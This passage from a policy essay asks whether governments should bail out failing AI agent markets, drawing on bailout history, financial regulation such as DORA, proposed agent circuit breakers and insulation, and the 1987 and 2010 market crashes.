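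Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes the most detailed case against a bailout. He finds that companies seeking rescue usually claim that they are too important to lose, and that they deserve help because they are basically sound or were hit by an outside shock. He argues that the AI industry isn't vital to the economy, that its collapse wouldn't spread through the financial system as a banking collapse does, and that the government could deal with the damage in other ways. A crash would still hurt many people. Scherer himself reports that eight US technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500 share index in March 2026, and that roughly 60% of Americans own shares.

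Others want Congress to commit in advance to refusing bailouts. The AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* proposes only that members of Congress say so. Epstein and Jarsulic (2026), in *No More Bailouts*, would go further by requiring failing AI and crypto firms to go through bankruptcy, with no money from Congress or the Federal Reserve. In a wider crisis, however, they would have the Fed cut interest rates, keep payment systems running and lend to small businesses and local governments. Rate cuts cause collective moral hazard in Farhi and Tirole's model, so a firm that expected one could still gain from taking the same risks as everyone else.

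Thirteen House Democrats introduced a resolution against an AI bailout on October 29, 2026 (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). The text calls for insolvent AI firms to go through ordinary bankruptcy and opposes emergency Fed loans, capital injections, debt guarantees and use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a pool of Treasury money originally meant for steadying the dollar (Casar, 2026). Five days later the Democrats won control of Congress, and Maxine Waters, one of the resolution's two lead sponsors, is expected to chair the House committee that oversees finance (Manríquez, *‘Let Them Fail’*, 2026). But the resolution would only state the House's opinion and wouldn't bind the Fed, the Treasury or a later Congress.

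It also covers only "insolvent" AI firms, those that owe more than they own. A firm that is short of cash but claims to be solvent could still ask for help. In a panic, the two are very hard to tell apart because nobody knows what the firm's assets will sell for.

Senator Adam Schiff made a similar promise in the Wall Street Journal in November, after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had cut the technology sector's value by $500 billion in six days. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), he wrote that if the sector collapsed, "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout". He also planned a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), which quotes a Semafor report that Democrats expect the message to appeal to voters.

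### Government stakes

While Democrats were promising to stay out, Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 he spoke of making the public partners in these companies, an idea that also has some support on the left, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. When TIME asked Trump about taking shares in the leading AI companies, he replied "I might", but he ruled out nationalising them, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

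By December 1, the government owned shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump had also raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, but he hadn't proposed it to the company, and the White House had given no size, price or date, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026).

Buying shares in a healthy company isn't a rescue, but it could make one more likely, because the government would share in the company's losses. The effect might be small. In the two-operator version of the invented example, if only one operator halts, outsiders lose $10 million and the company loses $30 million, and the state won't spend $25 million to prevent it. A 10% stake, the size of the government's holding in Intel, would add only $3 million to the state's potential loss. The state would have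 to own more than half of the company for its avoided losses to exceed the $25 million cost.

Political attachment probably matters more than the money. Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Osmonbekov, 2026). The government owned no part of Nvidia at the time, although Trump personally held millions of dollars' worth of its shares, according to CBS News. A president who intervenes in a company's choice of chief executive may find it hard to let that company fail, particularly after boasting about the profit on the government's shares.

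### From investors' losses to empty shelves

This debate is about investment losses. Schiff, Casar and the Open Markets Institute worry about share prices, data-centre loans and the people who would pay if the boom ended. None of them asks what a government should do if purchasing agents stopped ordering food. Schiff comes closest when he warns that AI companies may be liable for damage their agents do, which could turn a failure in an agent market into a bankruptcy.

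Some of it still applies to agent markets. Voters who don't want to rescue the owners of a data centre are unlikely to want to rescue the owners of an agent operator. Sacks's first argument, that rivals can replace a failed company, also applies if the rivals run on different models and have room for its customers.

Scherer's claim that the AI industry isn't vital may be right about a chatbot company today, but it applies poorly to an agent economy, because governments would only consider rescuing one after people had come to depend on it. If every grocer in a region ordered through agents, for example, the agents would be vital there.

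Voters could also be furious with the operator and still demand food in the shops by the weekend. Casar's resolution contains a similar conflict. It opposes special federal assistance to sustain the business operations of an insolvent AI firm, which, read literally, would rule out paying a bankrupt operator to keep orders flowing. Yet it also calls for these bankruptcies to support workers and consumers. When Carillion collapsed, Britain resolved the same conflict by saving the services but not the shareholders.

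### Lehman Brothers and AIG

The best-known test of a promise not to rescue failing firms took place over five days in September 2008. That March, the Federal Reserve had helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and critics had accused officials of rewarding recklessness. So when Lehman Brothers ran short of cash, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told Wall Street's leading bankers that he wouldn't use public money to save it. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

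On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG), in return for a stake of nearly 80%. AIG had sold other financial firms protection against losses on mortgage investments. As its credit rating fell, those firms could demand cash that it didn't have, and a bankruptcy would have left them all without protection at once. The same day, a large money market fund (an investment that people use much like a bank account) announced that losses on Lehman's debt had pushed its shares below their usual value of one dollar. By Friday the Treasury had promised to guarantee money market funds across the country.

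Officials later said that the Fed could lend only against good security, and that AIG had enough of it but Lehman did not. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records and concluded that Lehman did have enough, and that fear of the political reaction to another bailout had influenced the decision to let it fail. If Ball is right, public anger can stop a rescue, as this view predicts, but it did not prevent the rescue of AIG a day later.

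Letting Lehman fail also did little to make later promises of no bailouts credible. The finance ministers and central bankers of the G7, a group of rich countries, had seen what happened when a government kept its word not to rescue a firm. On October 10, 2008, they pledged to prevent the failure of any financial institution that was important to the whole system.

Lehman's collapse offers some support for the argument that useful assets survive. Barclays bought its main US brokerage business within a week, and thousands of employees kept their jobs. But the Fed had to lend to that business until the sale went through, so even the refusal to rescue Lehman involved public help. Much of the harm came from money that people couldn't reach. Some hedge funds, for example, waited years to get back assets they had left with Lehman's London office.

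An operator that only rents out purchasing agents has few such claims against it, so a government could probably let it go bankrupt if somebody else could take the orders. A company that guarantees payment to every supplier that sells to an agent would be more like AIG. Its failure would leave thousands of suppliers unsure whether they would get paid, and they might all stop shipping at once.

### Paying without a vote

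Even if a government keeps its promise not to rescue a failed market, the public may still cover some of the losses. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that this could happen through life insurance. Private credit funds, which make loans outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. Their parent companies often also own life insurers, which Dayen calls dumping grounds for bad loans. If those loans caused an insurer to fail, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders without a vote in Congress.

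Every state has such a fund. These funds generally raise money after an insurer fails by charging the surviving insurers, and most states let those insurers deduct at least part of the charge from their state taxes over several years. Taxpayers therefore pay some of the cost without an announced bailout. Casar's resolution wouldn't prevent this, because it deals with federal money and federal agencies.

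Dayen overstates the protection when he writes that the funds cover all of a failed insurer's liabilities. They have limits, commonly $250,000 for an annuity (a contract that pays a regular income). The insurer's owners would also lose their own capital first, and the AI company that took out the loan would still be in default. But the guarantee does weaken discipline before a failure, because savers who expect to get their money back have little reason to ask what their insurer is buying. This makes it easier for the insurer to keep lending to risky projects.

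United's bankruptcy had a similar hidden cost. In 2005 the airline handed its pension plans to the federal agency that insures private pensions, which took on about $6.6 billion of the shortfall. Premiums from other employers fund that agency, so taxpayers didn't pay directly. Still, existing law let an airline that the government had refused to rescue pass a large loss to a public insurer.

Deposit insurance is the closest equivalent for agent markets. Stablecoin issuers keep some of their reserves in banks. When regulators guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, they also protected $3.3 billion that backed USDC, the token agents use for nearly all their blockchain payments. Customers of a purchasing agent have no comparable fund. A promise not to rescue operators is therefore more believable than a promise not to rescue payment companies, whose money already passes through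 institutions the state protects.

### Raising the price of a rescue

Defenders of a ban can answer that it only has to make a rescue embarrassing enough that officials look harder for an alternative, even if they can still break it. A minister who has to publicly repeal a law to help a rich company will suffer more political damage than one who can quietly sign a loan.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the embarrassment of breaking the promise is as bad for officials as a $30 million loss. With a single operator, a rescue costs $25 million and prevents $50 million of harm. The net gain of $25 million is now less than the $30 million embarrassment, so officials let the operator fail. The promise works in this case because the operator can predict that decision and buys the backup.

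The political penalty does not prevent a rescue when two operators halt together, because the rescue then costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of harm, and the net gain of $50 million exceeds the penalty. Raising the penalty has the same effect as raising L, the fixed damage from a rescue in Farhi and Tirole's formula. It prevents small bailouts but not large ones, and it can give operators another reason to use the same model and fail together. A penalty that grew with the size of the rescue would avoid this, but voters may well be more forgiving in a big crisis than in a small one.

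Congress has tried a legal ban before. The 2008 law that funded the bank rescue barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. When the pandemic hit the markets in March 2020, Congress suspended the ban until the end of the year. The Treasury never revived the guarantee, but the Fed had already set up a lending programme to support the funds.

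The threat of serious political damage could also push officials towards help that the public is less likely to notice. Scherer uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. An official who has promised never to give an agent operator money might instead let it ignore a safety rule for six months. That could be worse for the public than a loan, because nobody would have to estimate the harm.

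A promise to let failed agent markets fail may do more to change the terms of a rescue than to prevent one. Officials who fear being accused of a bailout have a reason to wipe out the shareholders, remove the managers and make lenders take losses. Owners who expect to bear most of the loss from a halt will pay for a backup, even if they know the state will restore the service. A promise to make owners and lenders pay is also easier to keep than a promise to do nothing, because officials can keep it and still restore the service.

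## The view that rules set in advance can remove the need for a rescue

Officials can make an operator's owners pay and still keep food in the shops only if somebody can run the service without those owners. In 1984 regulators had no way to do this for a bank the size of Continental Illinois, so they rescued it. On the third view, the main lesson of the episode is that a government that has prepared nothing will probably end up paying, whatever it promised. Good preparation could remove most of the pressure for a rescue.

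Rules set in advance can make a rescue a bad deal, so that officials don't have to resist the temptation to pay for one. In the invented example, the state spends $25 million because a halt would otherwise cost the grocers and their customers $50 million. If some arrangement had already cut that loss to $20 million, the rescue would cost more than it saved, and a minister could refuse it even in a panic. Separate currencies, automatic halts and quick replacements for a failed operator all shrink the loss. A backstop funded by the industry doesn't shrink the loss, but it spares taxpayers much of the bill.

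### Giving agents their own money

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for AI agents. A firm would convert dollars into this currency to give its agents a budget, and people would supervise the exchange in both directions.

Suppose the grocers' and suppliers' agents trade in tokens, and the exchange converts at most $5 million a day between tokens and dollars. If a panic multiplies token prices tenfold overnight, it can drain at most $5 million from the grocers' bank accounts before someone looks at it in the morning. That would weaken the second link in the chain, where trouble among agents reaches people outside. Prepaid API credits already work a little like this. A firm usually can't turn them back into cash, so if its agents waste them, it loses only what it prepaid.

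A separate currency contains financial losses much better than practical ones, though. If the exchange closes, the suppliers hold tokens they can't use to pay their drivers, and deliveries stop. Insulation is most useful where agents trade things that nobody needs urgently, such as market research, and least useful for food.

Limits on withdrawals can also start a panic. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2014, some US money market funds could block withdrawals or charge a fee once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from funds approaching that threshold. The Commission later stopped tying blocks and fees to it. People holding an agent currency would have the same reason to get out before the exchange shut.

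*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes further barriers. Agents would reach outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would check their payments before the money moved. The paper mainly addresses the risk that many limited agents working together could become as capable as an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do, but the same barriers would also limit economic damage.

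They call the difficulty with this "the leakage problem". An agent market is valuable because it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets useful effects out can let harmful ones out too. They also concede that agents could send more requests than human checkers can handle. If a checker needs ten seconds per order, one person can approve 2,880 orders in an eight-hour shift. A region whose agents placed 100,000 orders a day would need about 35 checkers, whose wages could offset some of what the grocers saved by replacing their buyers. In practice, people could check only the large or odd orders, so a spiral of many small, ordinary-looking orders would get through.

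The bigger obstacle is getting anyone to adopt insulation. Full insulation would make the agent economy useless, as Tomašev and colleagues concede, and they call even partial insulation a collective action problem, since no firm can achieve it alone. Grocers typically keep one or two cents of profit on each dollar of sales. If an insulated payment system added half a cent to the cost of each dollar sold, a grocer who adopted it alone would lose a quarter to a half of that profit, and would still have empty shelves if everyone else's agents failed. So a law would have to impose insulation on all of them. It would also have to reverse a habit that is already forming, since agents now place most of their orders through shops' ordinary web pages.

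### Slowing or halting the agents

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or halts trading when prices or volumes cross a set limit. Stock exchanges have had them for decades. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes them for agent economies to stop trouble from spreading.

Software would monitor for warning signs: volatile prices, a sudden rise in how often agents trade with each other, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, or agents producing new tools at an unusual rate. The last indicates growing capability and would do little to help detect a bread shortage. The first response would be local, such as raising the cost of each transaction or limiting how many requests the fastest agents can send. The most drastic would be a system-wide pause on all non-essential agent activity. A pause would also trigger an investigation, and full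 trading would resume only after investigators had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

In the grocers' case, a spiral might begin when each shop's agent predicts a shortage and orders 200 crates of milk instead of its usual 100. A surcharge on unusually large orders might discourage this. If it didn't, the system could cap every agent at 120 crates. Suppliers' agents would then see demand rise by a fifth instead of doubling, and would have much less reason to raise prices.

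The pause is harder to get right. Investors still have their shares when a stock exchange reopens, but pausing the grocers' market stops the orders, which is the harm the circuit breaker was supposed to prevent. An hour's pause would do no damage, but trading can't fully resume until somebody has diagnosed the problem, and if that takes four days, the pause itself will have emptied the shelves. Exempting food as "essential" doesn't help, since the food orders may be the ones that are out of control. It would be better for suppliers to repeat last week's deliveries during a pause, which would keep the shops stocked even if some quantities were wrong.

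The limits are also hard to choose while the market is growing so fast. Given the growth in Forter's figures, a limit on trading volume that seemed generous in 2025 would have been triggered constantly a year later, and regulators who kept raising it to avoid false alarms might raise it too far.

Somebody also needs the power to stop the agents. An exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through its computers, but no one has that control when agents fill in forms on thousands of shops' websites. The companies behind the most popular agents could slow their own, but each would worry about losing customers to a rival that didn't. Stopping an agent may not stop the work it started. Tomašev and colleagues point out that overseers would have to track any tasks it had passed on to others.

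### Closing the company and keeping the service

Halting the agents does not help if the operator is bankrupt or its model has stopped working. The important factor is then substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply users can replace the failed service with another or with human work. Regulators can prepare for such failures through resolution, the orderly closure of a failed firm that keeps its essential services running and puts the losses on its owners and creditors. With good preparation, the disruption from a halt would spread less and officials would have an alternative to a rescue.

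Britain has tried something similar with household energy. When a supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, appoints a competitor to take over its customers, so their heating stays on. After gas prices shot up in 2021, Ofgem did this for 28 suppliers with more than two million households between them. The owners were not rescued, but the National Audit Office put the cost of these failures at £2.7 billion, which was added to everyone's energy bills. The procedure coped with these smaller failures but not with Bulb, which had about 1.6 million customers. No competitor was ready to absorb that many during the crisis, so the government paid to keep Bulb running for a year, until a rival bought it.

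Households can change energy supplier easily because the gas arrives through the same pipe. If a grocer changed the operator of its AI agent, the new operator would need to know what the shop sells, where it has accounts, what prices it has agreed and how much the agent may spend. The old operator could keep these records, along with the agent's past decisions, in a standard format that a competitor can load. Some of it wouldn't transfer well, because instructions refined for one model can produce different behaviour in another.

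Speed matters as much as format. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch to a competitor, normally within 30 days. That is fast enough for a company that is unhappy with its supplier, but too slow in the invented example, where a rescue starts to look worthwhile if the orders stop for more than five days.

Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure. People disagree about how well these plans have worked for banks, but an agent operator is simpler than a bank, so its plan could be fairly short. The plan would list the services that customers can't do without and the model, cloud and payment companies those services depend on. The operator would set aside enough cash to keep going for a few weeks, and its suppliers would agree in advance not to cut it off in a bankruptcy.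 A model provider could leave a copy of its weights with a trustee, who would release them to a new owner if the provider shut down. Each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. The trustee would also need an older version that worked, because a copy of a faulty model would be no use.

When every operator halts at once, the grocers can fall back only on people. Each shop could keep a buyer or two and practise ordering by telephone for one day every few months, without advance notice. Suppliers would have to join in, because even a skilled buyer can't order from a supplier that takes orders only from agents. The drill would be slow and would waste some food. Grocers would probably skip it if they could, since much of the benefit goes to their customers and to the taxpayers who might otherwise fund a rescue. But it is the only measure here that acts directly on both dependence, the first link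 of the chain, and entrenchment, the last, because people who regularly manage without their agents still know how to get rid of them.

### Which suppliers regulators already oversee

Financial regulators have begun to supervise the technology companies that banks depend on. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate suppliers as critical. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily its customers could replace it. Suppliers could respond before the final decision.

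The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies. It includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for their cloud services. The others are telecoms companies (Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Colt), data-centre owners (Equinix, InterXion), market data suppliers (Bloomberg, LSEG), software companies (SAP, FIS), and consulting and computer services providers (Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services).

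The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. It started in July 2026 with the same four cloud companies, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

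Neither list includes a dedicated AI model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google makes its own models, and the big cloud companies all sell access to models, so the oversight may reach some AI services indirectly. A UK parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. By early December, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers.

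On December 2, regulators at a conference in Paris signalled that the EU's DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Officials thought these companies would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

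Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, with fines in some circumstances. UK regulators can also write and enforce rules for the designated companies. According to Tech Monitor, these companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The UK rules also require them to plan for the end of a critical service, and DORA requires banks to have exit plans for their most important suppliers. Those two duties come closest to resolution planning, but neither regime gives the authorities a power like the FDIC's to take over a failing company and transfer its customers.

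Some of the gaps are already visible. In October 2025 a cloud outage hit numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, and designating the provider wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, pointed to disruptive incidents at suppliers that aren't on the EU list. On the day the authorities published that list, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare, which isn't on it, knocked ChatGPT and many other services offline. European regulators may also have limited control over American cloud companies, even though the list names some of their EU subsidiaries, as Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*.

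The main problem for the grocers is that both regimes exist to protect finance. If regulators designated a model provider because banks relied on it, the grocers might also get a more reliable model. But an operator that served only food shops would stay outside both regimes, however many people depended on those shops.

### A backstop with a price

Some failures may still need public money quickly. A backstop is a public promise, made before any failure, to cover losses or lend in a crisis. A priced backstop charges firms for that promise. This is meant to limit moral hazard, the fourth link, by giving firms less reason to rely on the promise carelessly.

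Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, set out the classic version of this view in *Lombard Street* (1873). He argued that the Bank of England should act as what economists now call a lender of last resort, a public body that lends in a panic to firms that can give good security. It should lend as much as they ask for, at a very high interest rate, and announce this policy beforehand. The high rate puts off anyone who doesn't need the money, and the demand for good security keeps out many firms that are bankrupt rather than just short of cash. Bagehot had seen something like this in 1866, when the Bank refused to save Overend Gurney, a large London lender, but lent heavily to others at rates of up to 10%.

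The rule suits a stablecoin issuer that holds US government debt, which is excellent security, but it suits an agent operator badly because software is poor security. A model provider could offer its chips, or even its weights, but weights lose value whenever a competitor releases a better model. It might make more sense to let the operator fail and lend to the food suppliers, secured by the money grocers owe them. That would follow the example of 1866, but it would help only if the suppliers' problem was a lack of money.

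Central banks have also found it hard to keep the price of emergency loans high in a crisis. Before August 2007, the Federal Reserve charged banks one percentage point above its target interest rate for its standard emergency loans. It halved that margin in August and again in March 2008. This is another case of time inconsistency, because a high price is useful before a crisis, but in a panic officials want banks to borrow.

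The US nuclear industry pays for its backstop in a different way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plant owners have to buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together come to roughly $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and the act commits Congress only to consider what else to do. The government originally promised up to $500 million per accident, but Congress changed the law in 1975 to move that burden to the industry.

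An agent industry could copy this. Suppose ten operators like the one in the invented example agree to share the cost of restoring service. If one halts, the other nine each pay about $2.8 million towards the $25 million, so each has a reason to check whether the others keep backups. If five halt together, the bill is $125 million and the five survivors owe $25 million each, which could bankrupt some of them. If all ten halt because they use the same faulty model, none is left to pay. A shared fund suits nuclear accidents much better, because a meltdown at one plant normally leaves the others able to earn money.

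A shared fund also has to avoid rewarding the firm that caused the trouble. If the other nine pay for everything, an operator can save $2 million by skipping its backup. The fund could prevent this by charging a fee to operators without one. Such an operator has a 10% chance of needing $25 million, so a fair fee is $2.5 million, and the operator will buy the backup because it is cheaper. But this works only if officials estimate the risk well. If they think the chance of a halt is only 5%, they will charge $1.25 million, and the operator will pay the fee and go without a backup. Any estimate below 8% has the same result. Nobody has much experience with failures of agent markets, so an error of that size seems quite likely.

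*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes a smaller measure, which is to make agents post a bond before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, its bond would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. This would discourage recklessness, but it wouldn't raise much money after a failure in which every agent had behaved reasonably, as in the spiral of milk orders.

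Price-Anderson also shows how a temporary backstop can become permanent. Congress first passed it for ten years, expecting private insurers to be ready to take over by then. It has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, for another 40 years. The cap on liability is a subsidy, since reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, which is small next to the cost of running one. The reactors themselves can still be closed, and owners have shut about a dozen since 2012, mostly because they were losing money.

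### Whether a designation promises a rescue

Most of these measures require officials to decide which companies matter most. Critics object that an official list of critical companies implies a promise to rescue them. If investors conclude that the government can't let a listed company fail, they may lend to it at lower interest rates and stop examining its risks closely. The moral hazard would then begin before any rescue.

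Some evidence for this comes from 1984, when Conover testified to Congress about the largest banks. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that shares in banks that seemed too big to fail gained around the time of the testimony, while shares in other banks lost value. Investors responded to the group of banks that the Wall Street Journal had named rather than to the policy Conover had intended. A regulator who publishes a list can't fully control how investors interpret it.

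Designating a company as systemically important sometimes gives it access to public money. A 2010 US law allows the Federal Reserve to lend, in unusual circumstances, to payment and clearing companies that officials have designated in this way. A company that settled most AI agents' payments could one day qualify.

The EU and UK regimes for technology suppliers offer no such loans. The UK government says its regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on, not the rest of the company. This fits the idea of saving a service without saving its owners.

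Designation as systemically important is also a burden, and some companies have worked hard to escape it. The insurer MetLife sued the US government over its designation and won in 2016. GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, sold most of its business and got its designation lifted the same year. The two companies would hardly have done this if they had seen designation as a valuable guarantee.

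AI companies seem keener. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who helps to run the EU's oversight, indicated in Paris that some of them had expressed interest in joining the DORA framework. They may want a label that reassures banks, which are lucrative customers, or they may see some protection in joining.

Keeping the list secret, or not making one, probably wouldn't help much. According to Seidman, investors saw through that kind of ambiguity after Continental. If every bank in London ran on the same AI model, the provider's lenders would know, but regulators might not unless they had collected the contracts. Regulators can't plan an orderly closure of the provider without knowing who depends on it.

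The objection is therefore a stronger argument against designating companies without planning for their failure than against designation itself. Lenders to a designated company will expect to lose money if it fails, as long as they can see how regulators would move its customers elsewhere and leave its debts with the failed company. The EU and UK regimes don't yet give lenders much reason to expect losses.

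## Whether losses would spread, and what flash crashes show

Preparing for the failure of an agent market is worth the expense only if trouble inside it would hurt people outside. Stock markets provide the longest record of evidence, because computers have traded shares in bulk since the 1980s. Computer programs played a disputed part in the crash of October 1987, which led a central bank to intervene. They played a central part in the flash crash of May 2010 and the near-collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, but no central bank intervened in either case.

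### October 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%, according to press coverage cited by Nygaard (2020) in *Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash*. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a computer model calculated how much of a fund to keep in shares at each price level. The fund sold as prices fell, usually by selling share-index futures (contracts that gain or lose value with the index), which was cheaper than selling the shares. The strategy could limit one fund's losses, but if many funds used it, each one's sales would push prices down and prompt the others to sell. Forced sales in crypto markets can trigger further forced sales in the same way.

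Carlson (2006), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, quotes a Wall Street Journal article from a week before the crash, which warned that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Share prices then fell by more than 9% in the week before the crash, and by Friday evening the funds had not made all the sales their models required. Other traders guessed that the remaining sales were coming and tried to sell first.

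On the Monday, portfolio insurers made about 40% of the sales in the futures market, not counting sales by market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day. Official inquiries disagreed about how much this mattered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, thought portfolio insurance had done harm in several ways. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where much of the futures trading took place, called it one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator said the trading data didn't fit the theory of a downward spiral at all.

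The threat to the wider financial system came through payments. Futures traders must put up a deposit, called margin, and add to it when they lose money. The exchange's clearinghouse collects from the losers and pays the winners. After the crash, it demanded about ten times the usual amount. Its members needed the money before trading opened on Tuesday, and the banks they borrowed from were already worried about lending so much to Wall Street. By noon on Tuesday, two members still hadn't received money the clearinghouse owed them, and false rumours spread that it was insolvent.

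Before the markets opened that day, the Federal Reserve had announced "its readiness to serve as a source of liquidity" (ready cash). It lowered overnight interest rates from over 7.5% to about 7%, and its officials telephoned senior bankers in New York to keep them lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reportedly reached $1.4 billion that day, up from a normal $200 million to $400 million. According to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, the economist Ben Bernanke, who later ran the Fed, reasoned in 1990 that these loans must have looked unprofitable to the banks, since otherwise nobody would have had to persuade them.

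This was a mild public rescue. The Fed protected the system that moved money between investors, but those who sold on Monday were left with their losses. The rate cut was also untargeted help of the kind that worries Farhi and Tirole. The wider economy escaped serious harm, and the United States didn't enter a recession until 1990. Nobody can know, though, what would have happened if the clearinghouse had failed.

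Portfolio insurance wasn't banned after the 1987 crash, but its use shrank because it hadn't protected its customers. Automated trading as a whole kept growing. The exchanges added circuit breakers, which today halt US share trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20%, according to Federal Reserve History.

### May 6, 2010

The next big test, on May 6, 2010, was much faster. Share prices were already falling that day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the step-by-step account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, in *The Flash Crash*.

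The fund company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it would try to sell about 900. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth and volume doubled, it would try to sell about 1,800. Heavy trading can be a sign of panic, so the program could sell faster just when buyers were getting scarce.

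High-frequency traders, whose computers can trade many times a second, and other buyers absorbed the first sales, but there were too few buyers for the sales that followed. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

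At that moment the CME's system automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When the market reopened with an auction, prices steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the plunge.

Individual shares fared worse, because the pause covered only futures. CME Group told Congress that share prices kept dropping steeply after the futures had stopped. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, including the consulting company Accenture's, but CME Group pointed out that orders moved to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. Accenture shares, which had been trading at around $40, briefly sold for one cent. Market makers had to offer a price at all times, so some offered to buy at one cent, never expecting anyone to accept. Once the higher offers were gone,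 automatic orders to sell at any price were filled at one cent.

Schapiro (2010) reports in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute and a half. At its lowest it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, just short of the 10% fall that would have triggered the market-wide circuit breaker of the time.

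Kirilenko and his coauthors had records of every E-mini trade that day and the three days before. They compared each second's change in traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the previous 20, and tested whether the relationship changed during the crash. It didn't change significantly for the high-frequency traders as prices fell, but it did for the slower market makers. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell.

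The fastest programs therefore seem to have traded much as they did on calm days, but this didn't prevent a crash. A regulator who had tested each program separately the week before might have found nothing wrong. Schapiro testified, however, that some firms in the share market stopped buying after prices fell quickly. Many firms have their own automatic pauses, and the regulators concluded in a summary reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) that a pause that is prudent for one firm can leave a market without buyers if all the firms pause together.

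Much of the loss fell on small investors. Many had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically when its price falls to a chosen level. Schapiro (2010) said in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that more than $2 billion of individuals' stop-loss orders were triggered in half an hour. She estimated that these investors lost over $200 million if they sold at an average of 10% below the day's closing price. Some also got large tax bills the next year, according to listeners of Marketplace (2011).

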